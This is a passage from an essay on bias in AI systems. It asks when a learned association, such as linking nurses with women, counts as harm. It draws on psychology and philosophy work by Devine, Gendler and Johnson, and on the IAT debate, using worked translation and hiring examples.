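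The harm that AI adds also depends on what people would have seen otherwise. In the 2024 study by Guilbeault and colleagues, 62% of nearly 3,000 social categories leaned male in Google Images, compared with 56% in Google News. Someone who illustrates a talk with a generated picture of a male banker might have found much the same picture through a search. The difference in harm between generated pictures and search results could be large for Stable Diffusion's financial managers and close to zero for other subjects.

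Long-term evidence from outside the laboratory is scarce. Vlasceanu and Amodio's comparison of countries uses real search results, but it suggests that societies influence algorithms and provides little evidence that algorithms influence societies. A stronger study would randomly assign people to use either an ordinary image generator or one with balanced output, then track their beliefs and choices for months.

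A widely used AI model would spread a correction as widely as a stereotype. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with moving dots, the average error of people who worked with an accurate algorithm fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In another study, gender-balanced search results made participants more willing to hire women as perukers (wig makers).

The argument from scale is most convincing when AI gives advice. If a recruiter follows a biased recommendation, the applicant loses the interview whether or not the recruiter believes the recommendation or remembers it later. If thousands of recruiters use the same tool, those losses add up even if the tool has no lasting effect on what any of them thinks.

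## When is a learned association a harm, and when is it knowledge?

An applicant who misses an interview because of biased advice has plainly lost something. It is less clear what anyone loses when a language model merely links "nurse" with "she". Nearly nine in ten American nurses are women, so the link is also correct information about the world. Whether it does harm may depend on the task:

- A user wants an English version of the Turkish sentence "o bir hemşire". Turkish uses "o" for both "he" and "she", and the model writes "she is a nurse".
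- Another user asks for a series of stories set in a hospital. The nurse is a woman in all of them.
- A hospital uses the model to rank applicants for a nursing job, and it places women slightly above men with the same qualifications.

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about which of these outputs are harmful and about what would make them so.

### Harm in the portrayal itself

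Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues distinguished allocative from representational harm in 2017. Crawford explained the distinction in a keynote that year. One of her examples, Gizmodo reported, was Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that searches for "black-sounding" names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who saw these advertisements might turn an applicant away, which would be an allocative harm. Crawford thought the link between black people and crime was also harmful outside hiring because of how it represents black people to everyone else.

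In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2023) support this view by arguing that such portrayals help to keep some groups in a lower position in society. Because the harm is to the group's standing, it affects every member, including those who never see the output. Their examples come from software that labels photographs. Some programs systematically mislabel women doctors as "nurse". Others tend to label men by their profession and women by their appearance. Katzman and colleagues consider this harmful even if every label is correct, because it suggests that work matters more for men and looks matter more for women.

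By the same reasoning, the hospital stories could be harmful even though each one is believable. The translation is a milder case. The ranking doesn't portray anyone to the public, so the main complaint against it would be allocative harm.

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) treats stereotyping as something an output does and representational harm as an effect the output can have. The distinction comes from speech act theory, which separates the words someone says, what she does by saying them, and what happens as a result. Someone who says "Can you pass the salt?" is making a request, and the result may be that she gets the salt. On this account, an output stereotypes a group if it presents the members as like one another and unlike other people, and treats some trait as a mark of really belonging to the group. The trait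 can be bad, neutral or flattering. The output is harmful if it further entrenches a harmful social hierarchy.

One story about a woman who is a nurse does none of this. The pattern appears only across many stories, and Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse individual outputs rather than distributions of outputs.

They also hold that the entrenchment happens when the model produces the output, whereas people's beliefs and feelings may change then or later. It is hard to see what entrenchment consists of if nobody's beliefs, feelings or conduct ever change. If a user deleted a demeaning story unread, the story would apparently still have done harm by this definition.

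A defender can reply that a group's standing partly consists of how others portray it. When Google Photos labelled a picture of black people "gorillas", the label was insulting whether or not anyone came to believe it. This reply is convincing for insults, which have a meaning that everyone recognises, but much less so for a fictional nurse whom the story treats with respect.

Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, object that most definitions of representational harm mention only visible behaviour. They define the harm as a change in what someone believes, feels or considers possible, and treat any discrimination that follows as evidence of it. Suppose a bank's software wrongly labels a man a credit risk but approves his loan anyway. He has lost no money, but if he now thinks less of himself, Chien and Danks would say that he may have suffered a representational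 harm.

Chien and Danks list several harms, one of which is that a person may consider fewer options. They cite research in which men in nursing face questions about their competence and masculinity. A boy who reads only about women nurses might never think of becoming a nurse. In another example, ChatGPT answered a question about famous soccer stars with a list of men, and Chien and Danks ask whether this could put other people off the sport. They did not test this, but they suggest using existing psychological questionnaires to do so. They admit that following people up could take years and that it would be hard to trace a change to one conversation.

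On this view, a story does no harm if nobody reads it, so Chien and Danks are closer to people who care only about effects than their subject suggests. They also accept that some associations are unobjectionable. A model that links less education with lower creditworthiness may be describing the economy correctly, and removing the link could lead a bank to lend to people who can't repay without support.

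Trying to fix one bad portrayal can create another. Katzman and colleagues point out that software with no labels for social groups avoids forcing people into categories, but would describe a march of women suffragists as "people", "walking" and "street". Giving every group the same mix of labels can hide real differences in how people live. Likewise, a model that made half of all fictional nurses men would avoid the stereotype, but would be a poor choice for a story about why a mostly female profession has struggled for better pay.

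### Harm only through effects

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many never explained what was wrong with the behaviour they measured. About a third showed no apparent moral concern and often discussed only how well the system worked. Thirty gave allocative harm as a reason for the research, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on word embeddings were especially likely to mention unfair résumé screening as a possible consequence without checking whether it happened.

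Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, how, to whom and why. Their example is software that detects offensive posts and rates African-American English as more offensive than other English. Calling this "racial bias" leaves the harm unstated. A researcher could be more specific by stating that the software may remove more posts by people who write in this dialect, lead readers to think worse of it, and make its speakers change how they write to be heard.

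This demand suits people who think an association matters only for its effects, but Blodgett and colleagues also want researchers to treat representational harms as "harmful in their own right". Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a guide to an open-source toolkit, comes closer to considering only effects. It defines unfairness by a system's impact on people, whatever the cause or intent, so it avoids the word "bias" when describing what the toolkit does.

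In the translation, the people at risk are men who are nurses. Suppose that 88% of the nurses in the Turkish texts are women and that nothing else in the texts shows a nurse's sex. The developers could have the model always write "she", or have it write "she" at random 88% of the time:

| Rule | Errors about women | Errors about men | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "she" | 0% | 100% | 12% |
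| "She" 88% of the time | 12% | 88% | 21% |

All the errors made by the rule with the fewest errors are about men. Someone still has to judge whether it is acceptable for one group to bear every mistake, and counting effects doesn't settle that. A better solution is to avoid the choice, as Google Translate did in 2018 when it began to offer both a feminine and a masculine translation of some Turkish sentences.

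The stories would be harmful only if they changed what readers think, feel or do. The experiments with pictures suggest that a few more examples have little effect on people who already know a job well. The ranking is the clearest case of harm, because the hospital can count the men who would have got an interview if the model had ignored their sex.

Some wrongs seem to have no effects. If a neighbour despises Margaret for being old but never shows it, and she never finds out, many people would say that he still wrongs her. Someone who cares only about effects can reply that the neighbour's contempt is what makes this wrong. If a model has no contempt, the example gives no reason to object to a learned association that has no effects.

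Studies can miss real effects. Chien and Danks say that small effects on individuals can add up, and Blodgett and colleagues warn against measuring only what is convenient. These are reasons to run longer and larger studies, but they don't show that the unmeasured effects exist.

### Knowing a stereotype without believing it

A person can know that people think of nurses as women without agreeing. Devine (1989), in *Stereotypes and Prejudice*, argued that earlier psychologists had confused knowing a stereotype with agreeing with it when they treated prejudice as inevitable. Prejudice would be inevitable if everyone in a society learned its stereotypes and knowing a stereotype amounted to prejudice.

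In Devine's first study, 40 white American students listed the contents of the cultural stereotype of black people, whether or not they believed it. She then used a questionnaire to divide them into a more prejudiced and a less prejudiced group. Of the more prejudiced students, 55% listed laziness, compared with 75% of the less prejudiced students, but neither this difference nor any other between the groups was statistically significant. Two judges who read the lists could not reliably tell which group a student belonged to.

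The second study tested whether the stereotype affects people who reject it. Devine flashed words at the edge of 78 white students' vision, too briefly for them to read. For some students, 80% of the words related to the stereotype, and for the others 20% did. The students then read about Donald, a man of unstated race who refuses to pay his rent until his landlord repaints his flat. Those who had seen more of the stereotyped words rated him as more hostile (7.52 compared with 6.87 on a scale from 0 to 10), although none of the words was directly about hostility. The effect did not differ significantly between more and less prejudiced students.

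In a third study, students wrote down their thoughts about black people, and only the less prejudiced ones replaced stereotyped thoughts with thoughts about equality. Devine concluded that the stereotype comes to everyone's mind automatically, and that people low in prejudice then deliberately override it.

The claim that people know the same stereotypes has held up better than the claim that the stereotypes come to mind equally strongly. With 78 students, the second study could easily have missed a difference between the groups. The words it flashed included "lazy" and "welfare" as well as names for black people, so they may have brought the stereotype to mind in students who would not have thought of it from the names alone. In *Automatic and controlled activation of stereotypes*, Locke, MacLeod and Walker (1994) criticised the evidence on several grounds and tried another method. In 1997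 Lorella Lepore and Rupert Brown flashed words that referred to the group without the negative traits, and only the more prejudiced participants then formed a worse impression of the man they read about.

To apply the distinction to a model, evaluators need a way to tell knowledge from endorsement. Since developers train models to disavow stereotypes, a model's behavior across tasks is more informative than its statements about itself. A model might correctly answer that people associate nurses with women and use that fact to write a realistic story set in a 1950s hospital, but still rank men and women with the same record equally. That model has the information but doesn't use it where it shouldn't. If the association also affects the ranking, the model is using it where it shouldn't, whether or not anyone calls it knowledge.

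In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai and colleagues say they don't necessarily want a model with no implicit bias, because it might be unable to detect stereotypes. For example, a content moderator that had never learned which groups people call lazy would miss many insults. But learning an association isn't enough to make a model detect bias. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own biased answers, it mostly failed to detect the bias. A model might also be able to store the fact that people link nurses with women without favouring women when it ranks nurses. The need to detect stereotypes is therefore a good reason not to delete associations wholesale, but it doesn't justify letting them affect every task.

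### Is an association already a prejudice?

In 2004, the psychologists Hal Arkes and Philip Tetlock raised a similar question about the Implicit Association Test (IAT) by asking whether Jesse Jackson would "fail" it. Jackson, a black civil rights leader, had said how painful it was to hear footsteps behind him, think of robbery, and feel relieved to see someone white. Arkes and Tetlock argued that an IAT score could reflect something other than hostility, such as knowledge of a cultural stereotype, shame about how society has treated a group, or a reasonable response to crime statistics.

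Banaji, Nosek and Greenwald (2004), in *No Place for Nostalgia in Science*, replied that Arkes and Tetlock were using an outdated idea of prejudice. In their view, endorsement applies to attitudes that people state, and speaking of endorsing an implicit attitude makes no more sense than speaking of "a dog endorsing a bone". They also argued that prejudice does not require hostility. Americans have very positive attitudes towards women in general, yet women face discrimination, particularly when they step outside expected roles. Banaji and colleagues saw no reason to dismiss what the IAT measures as "mere association" if its scores predict unfriendly or unfair behaviour.

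Tetlock and Arkes (2004) replied in *The Implicit Prejudice Exchange* by separating facts from values. They argued that psychologists can measure whether someone's response time fell by 30 milliseconds, but have no special authority on the moral and political question of whether that person deserves blame. They also complained that the theory was too hard to refute. If IAT scores match people's stated prejudice, researchers count this as support, and if they don't, researchers can say that people are suppressing their bias.

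Tetlock and Arkes said they would change their minds if the IAT were strongly linked to prejudice in the traditional sense, which combines antipathy, rigidity and false belief. Evidence that the test predicted discrimination in the legal sense, such as unequal treatment of equally qualified black and white applicants, would also count against their view. They thought the most promising evidence was a then-unpublished meta-analysis in which the IAT predicted discrimination better than self-reports did. It was published in 2009, but later, larger studies have not supported that ranking. Mitchell and Tetlock (2018) remained unconvinced, and wrote that it was hard to find another psychological construct so popular and "so misunderstood".

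Banaji and colleagues are right that people can treat a group unfairly without hating it, and Tetlock and Arkes are right that calling someone prejudiced is an accusation that a response time can't justify. Antipathy is probably irrelevant for a model, but rigidity and error are easy to test. If the Turkish text adds that the nurse is somebody's father and the model still writes "she", its generalisation is both rigid and wrong.

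### When the stereotype is accurate

The social psychologist Lee Jussim has long argued that his field wrongly treats stereotypes as false by definition. He collected studies that compared people's beliefs about groups with census figures and similar data. The correlations were often above 0.5, which is high for social psychology. In 2015, Jussim and colleagues concluded that stereotype accuracy is among the field's largest and most repeatable findings. They acknowledged exceptions, such as beliefs about national character, which match measured personality poorly.

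Whether a stereotype counts as accurate depends on the measure. Jussim usually accepts an estimate within ten percentage points of the truth. By that standard, someone who thinks 97% of nurses are women is accurate if the true figure is 88%. But that person also thinks only 3% of nurses are men, when the true figure is 12%, and so underestimates the share of men by three quarters. A high correlation between estimates and true figures would not reveal this exaggeration either, as with word embeddings.

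The psychologists Lin Bian and Andrei Cimpian objected in 2017 that most stereotypes are not beliefs about percentages. People usually think in generic sentences such as "mosquitoes carry malaria", which they accept although very few mosquitoes do. Someone may estimate sensibly how many nurses are women and also believe that nursing is somehow *for* women, which census data can't confirm. Jussim replies to such objections that critics who say the accuracy of stereotypes can't be tested have no grounds for calling them inaccurate. That is fair, but it leaves open whether the belief he tested is the one that affects how people treat each other.

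These percentages are easier to measure in a model than in a person, because a researcher can read the probability the model assigns to "she" or count the pronouns in a thousand of its stories. But if the model always picks the more likely word, every nurse it writes about will be a woman, even if the probability is accurate.

### True generalisations that still wrong someone

In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, the evening before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin, who was black and a member of the club, told her she could ask one of the attendants, all of whom were in uniform.

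The philosopher Tamar Gendler discussed this case in a 2011 paper on how implicit bias harms our thinking. The woman may well have been right that most black men at the club worked there. Suppose 18 of the 20 black men there that evening were attendants. Someone who knew only that a man there was black could then put the chance that he was an attendant at 90%. But every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin did not, so for him the chance was zero. The woman relied on a true generalisation when she could already see that Franklin was not an attendant.

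Gendler thinks this creates a dilemma for anyone who lives in an unequal society. They can avoid learning such base rates (how common something is in a group) and remain ignorant of facts about their society. Or they can learn them and then work to keep them from coming to mind at the wrong moment, and good intentions may not be enough for that. Gendler is also known for the idea of an "alief", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a habitual response that ties together what a person perceives, feels and is inclined to do. Unlike a belief, an alief doesn't change when the person learns better.

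The generalisation could have led to harm even if the woman had reasoned well. Without uniforms, her guess would have been sensible, but a wrong guess would still have harmed Franklin and the other black members, and would have done so again each time somebody made it. She could also have avoided the risk, and lost nothing, by asking where to collect her coat.

The philosopher Erin Beeghly argued in 2018 that failure to treat people as individuals is an overrated explanation of why stereotyping is wrong, however one interprets it. Many people would explain the wrong done to Franklin this way. But everyone relies on generalisations about people, often harmlessly. A doctor who offers Margaret a bone scan because she is 80 does her no wrong. Beeghly accepts that stereotyping is often wrong but doubts that failure to treat someone as an individual is always the reason, so each case needs a closer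 look at what the generalisation does to the person.

Jessie Munton, another philosopher, argued in 2019 that a belief in an accurate statistic can be flawed even before anyone acts on it. A person who believes a statistic also has some idea, usually unspoken, of where else it would hold, and that idea can be wrong even when the statistic is right. For example, someone may know that 88% of nurses are women and assume the figure would hold in any country or century because it reflects what women and men are suited to. If it depends instead on who could train and whom schools encouraged, that person will make bad predictions as soon as those things change.

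This explains why the same association is more defensible in the translation than in the ranking. The translator needs to know how likely it is that a nurse is a woman, and the statistic is about exactly that. The hospital needs to know how likely it is that an applicant will be good at the job. Suppose 88 women and 12 men apply, all of them qualified nurses, and half of each group are excellent:

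P(woman | excellent) = 44/50 = 88%

P(excellent | woman) = 44/88 = 50%

P(excellent | man) = 6/12 = 50%

Most of the excellent applicants are women only because most of the applicants are women. A model that gives women extra credit for resembling a typical nurse is using a statistic that is true but irrelevant to how good each applicant is. For the stories, the statistic supports making most of the nurses women, but not all of them.

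### Bias without attitudes

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argued in *The Structure of Bias* (2020) that bias doesn't require a stored stereotype, even in people. She identifies a biased process by its function, which is to take in the information that someone belongs to a social group and produce a conclusion about that person that goes beyond it. On this account, the ranking can be biased even if the model neither dislikes men nor believes anything about them.

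Suppose two shop assistants each meet Margaret. The first believes that old people are bad with computers, and infers that Margaret is. The second has no such belief. He compares each new customer with the most similar ones he remembers, and those most like Margaret happened to need help with computers. Both men reach the same conclusion from her age, so by Johnson's account both are biased, although a search of the second man's beliefs would find no stereotype. Some simple computer programs classify cases as the second man does, by finding the most similar examples in their data.

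Johnson's account lets researchers call a model biased without claiming that it has beliefs, feelings or anything like an alief. Its weakness is its breadth, since it counts both the doctor who offers Margaret a bone scan and a model that writes "she is a nurse" as biased. A supporter can reply that the definition is only meant to identify biases, and that deciding which ones are bad is a separate task. That seems right, but then proving that a model is biased in Johnson's sense doesn't yet prove that it does anything wrong.

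Johnson also explains why a bad bias is hard to remove. A hospital could hide applicants' names and sex, but the model might still favour those who attended a women's college, much as models in the résumé experiments responded to historically black colleges. Johnson calls this the proxy problem. The college is easy to hide because it is little evidence of nursing ability. Gaps in service are harder to deal with, since a gap may reflect both motherhood and less recent practice on a ward. Hiding the gaps may make the ranking less accurate, but leaving them in may put mothers at a disadvantage. Johnson argues that no purely technical method can make that choice, so the hospital has to decide how much recent practice matters for the job and whether a short refresher course would make up for a gap.
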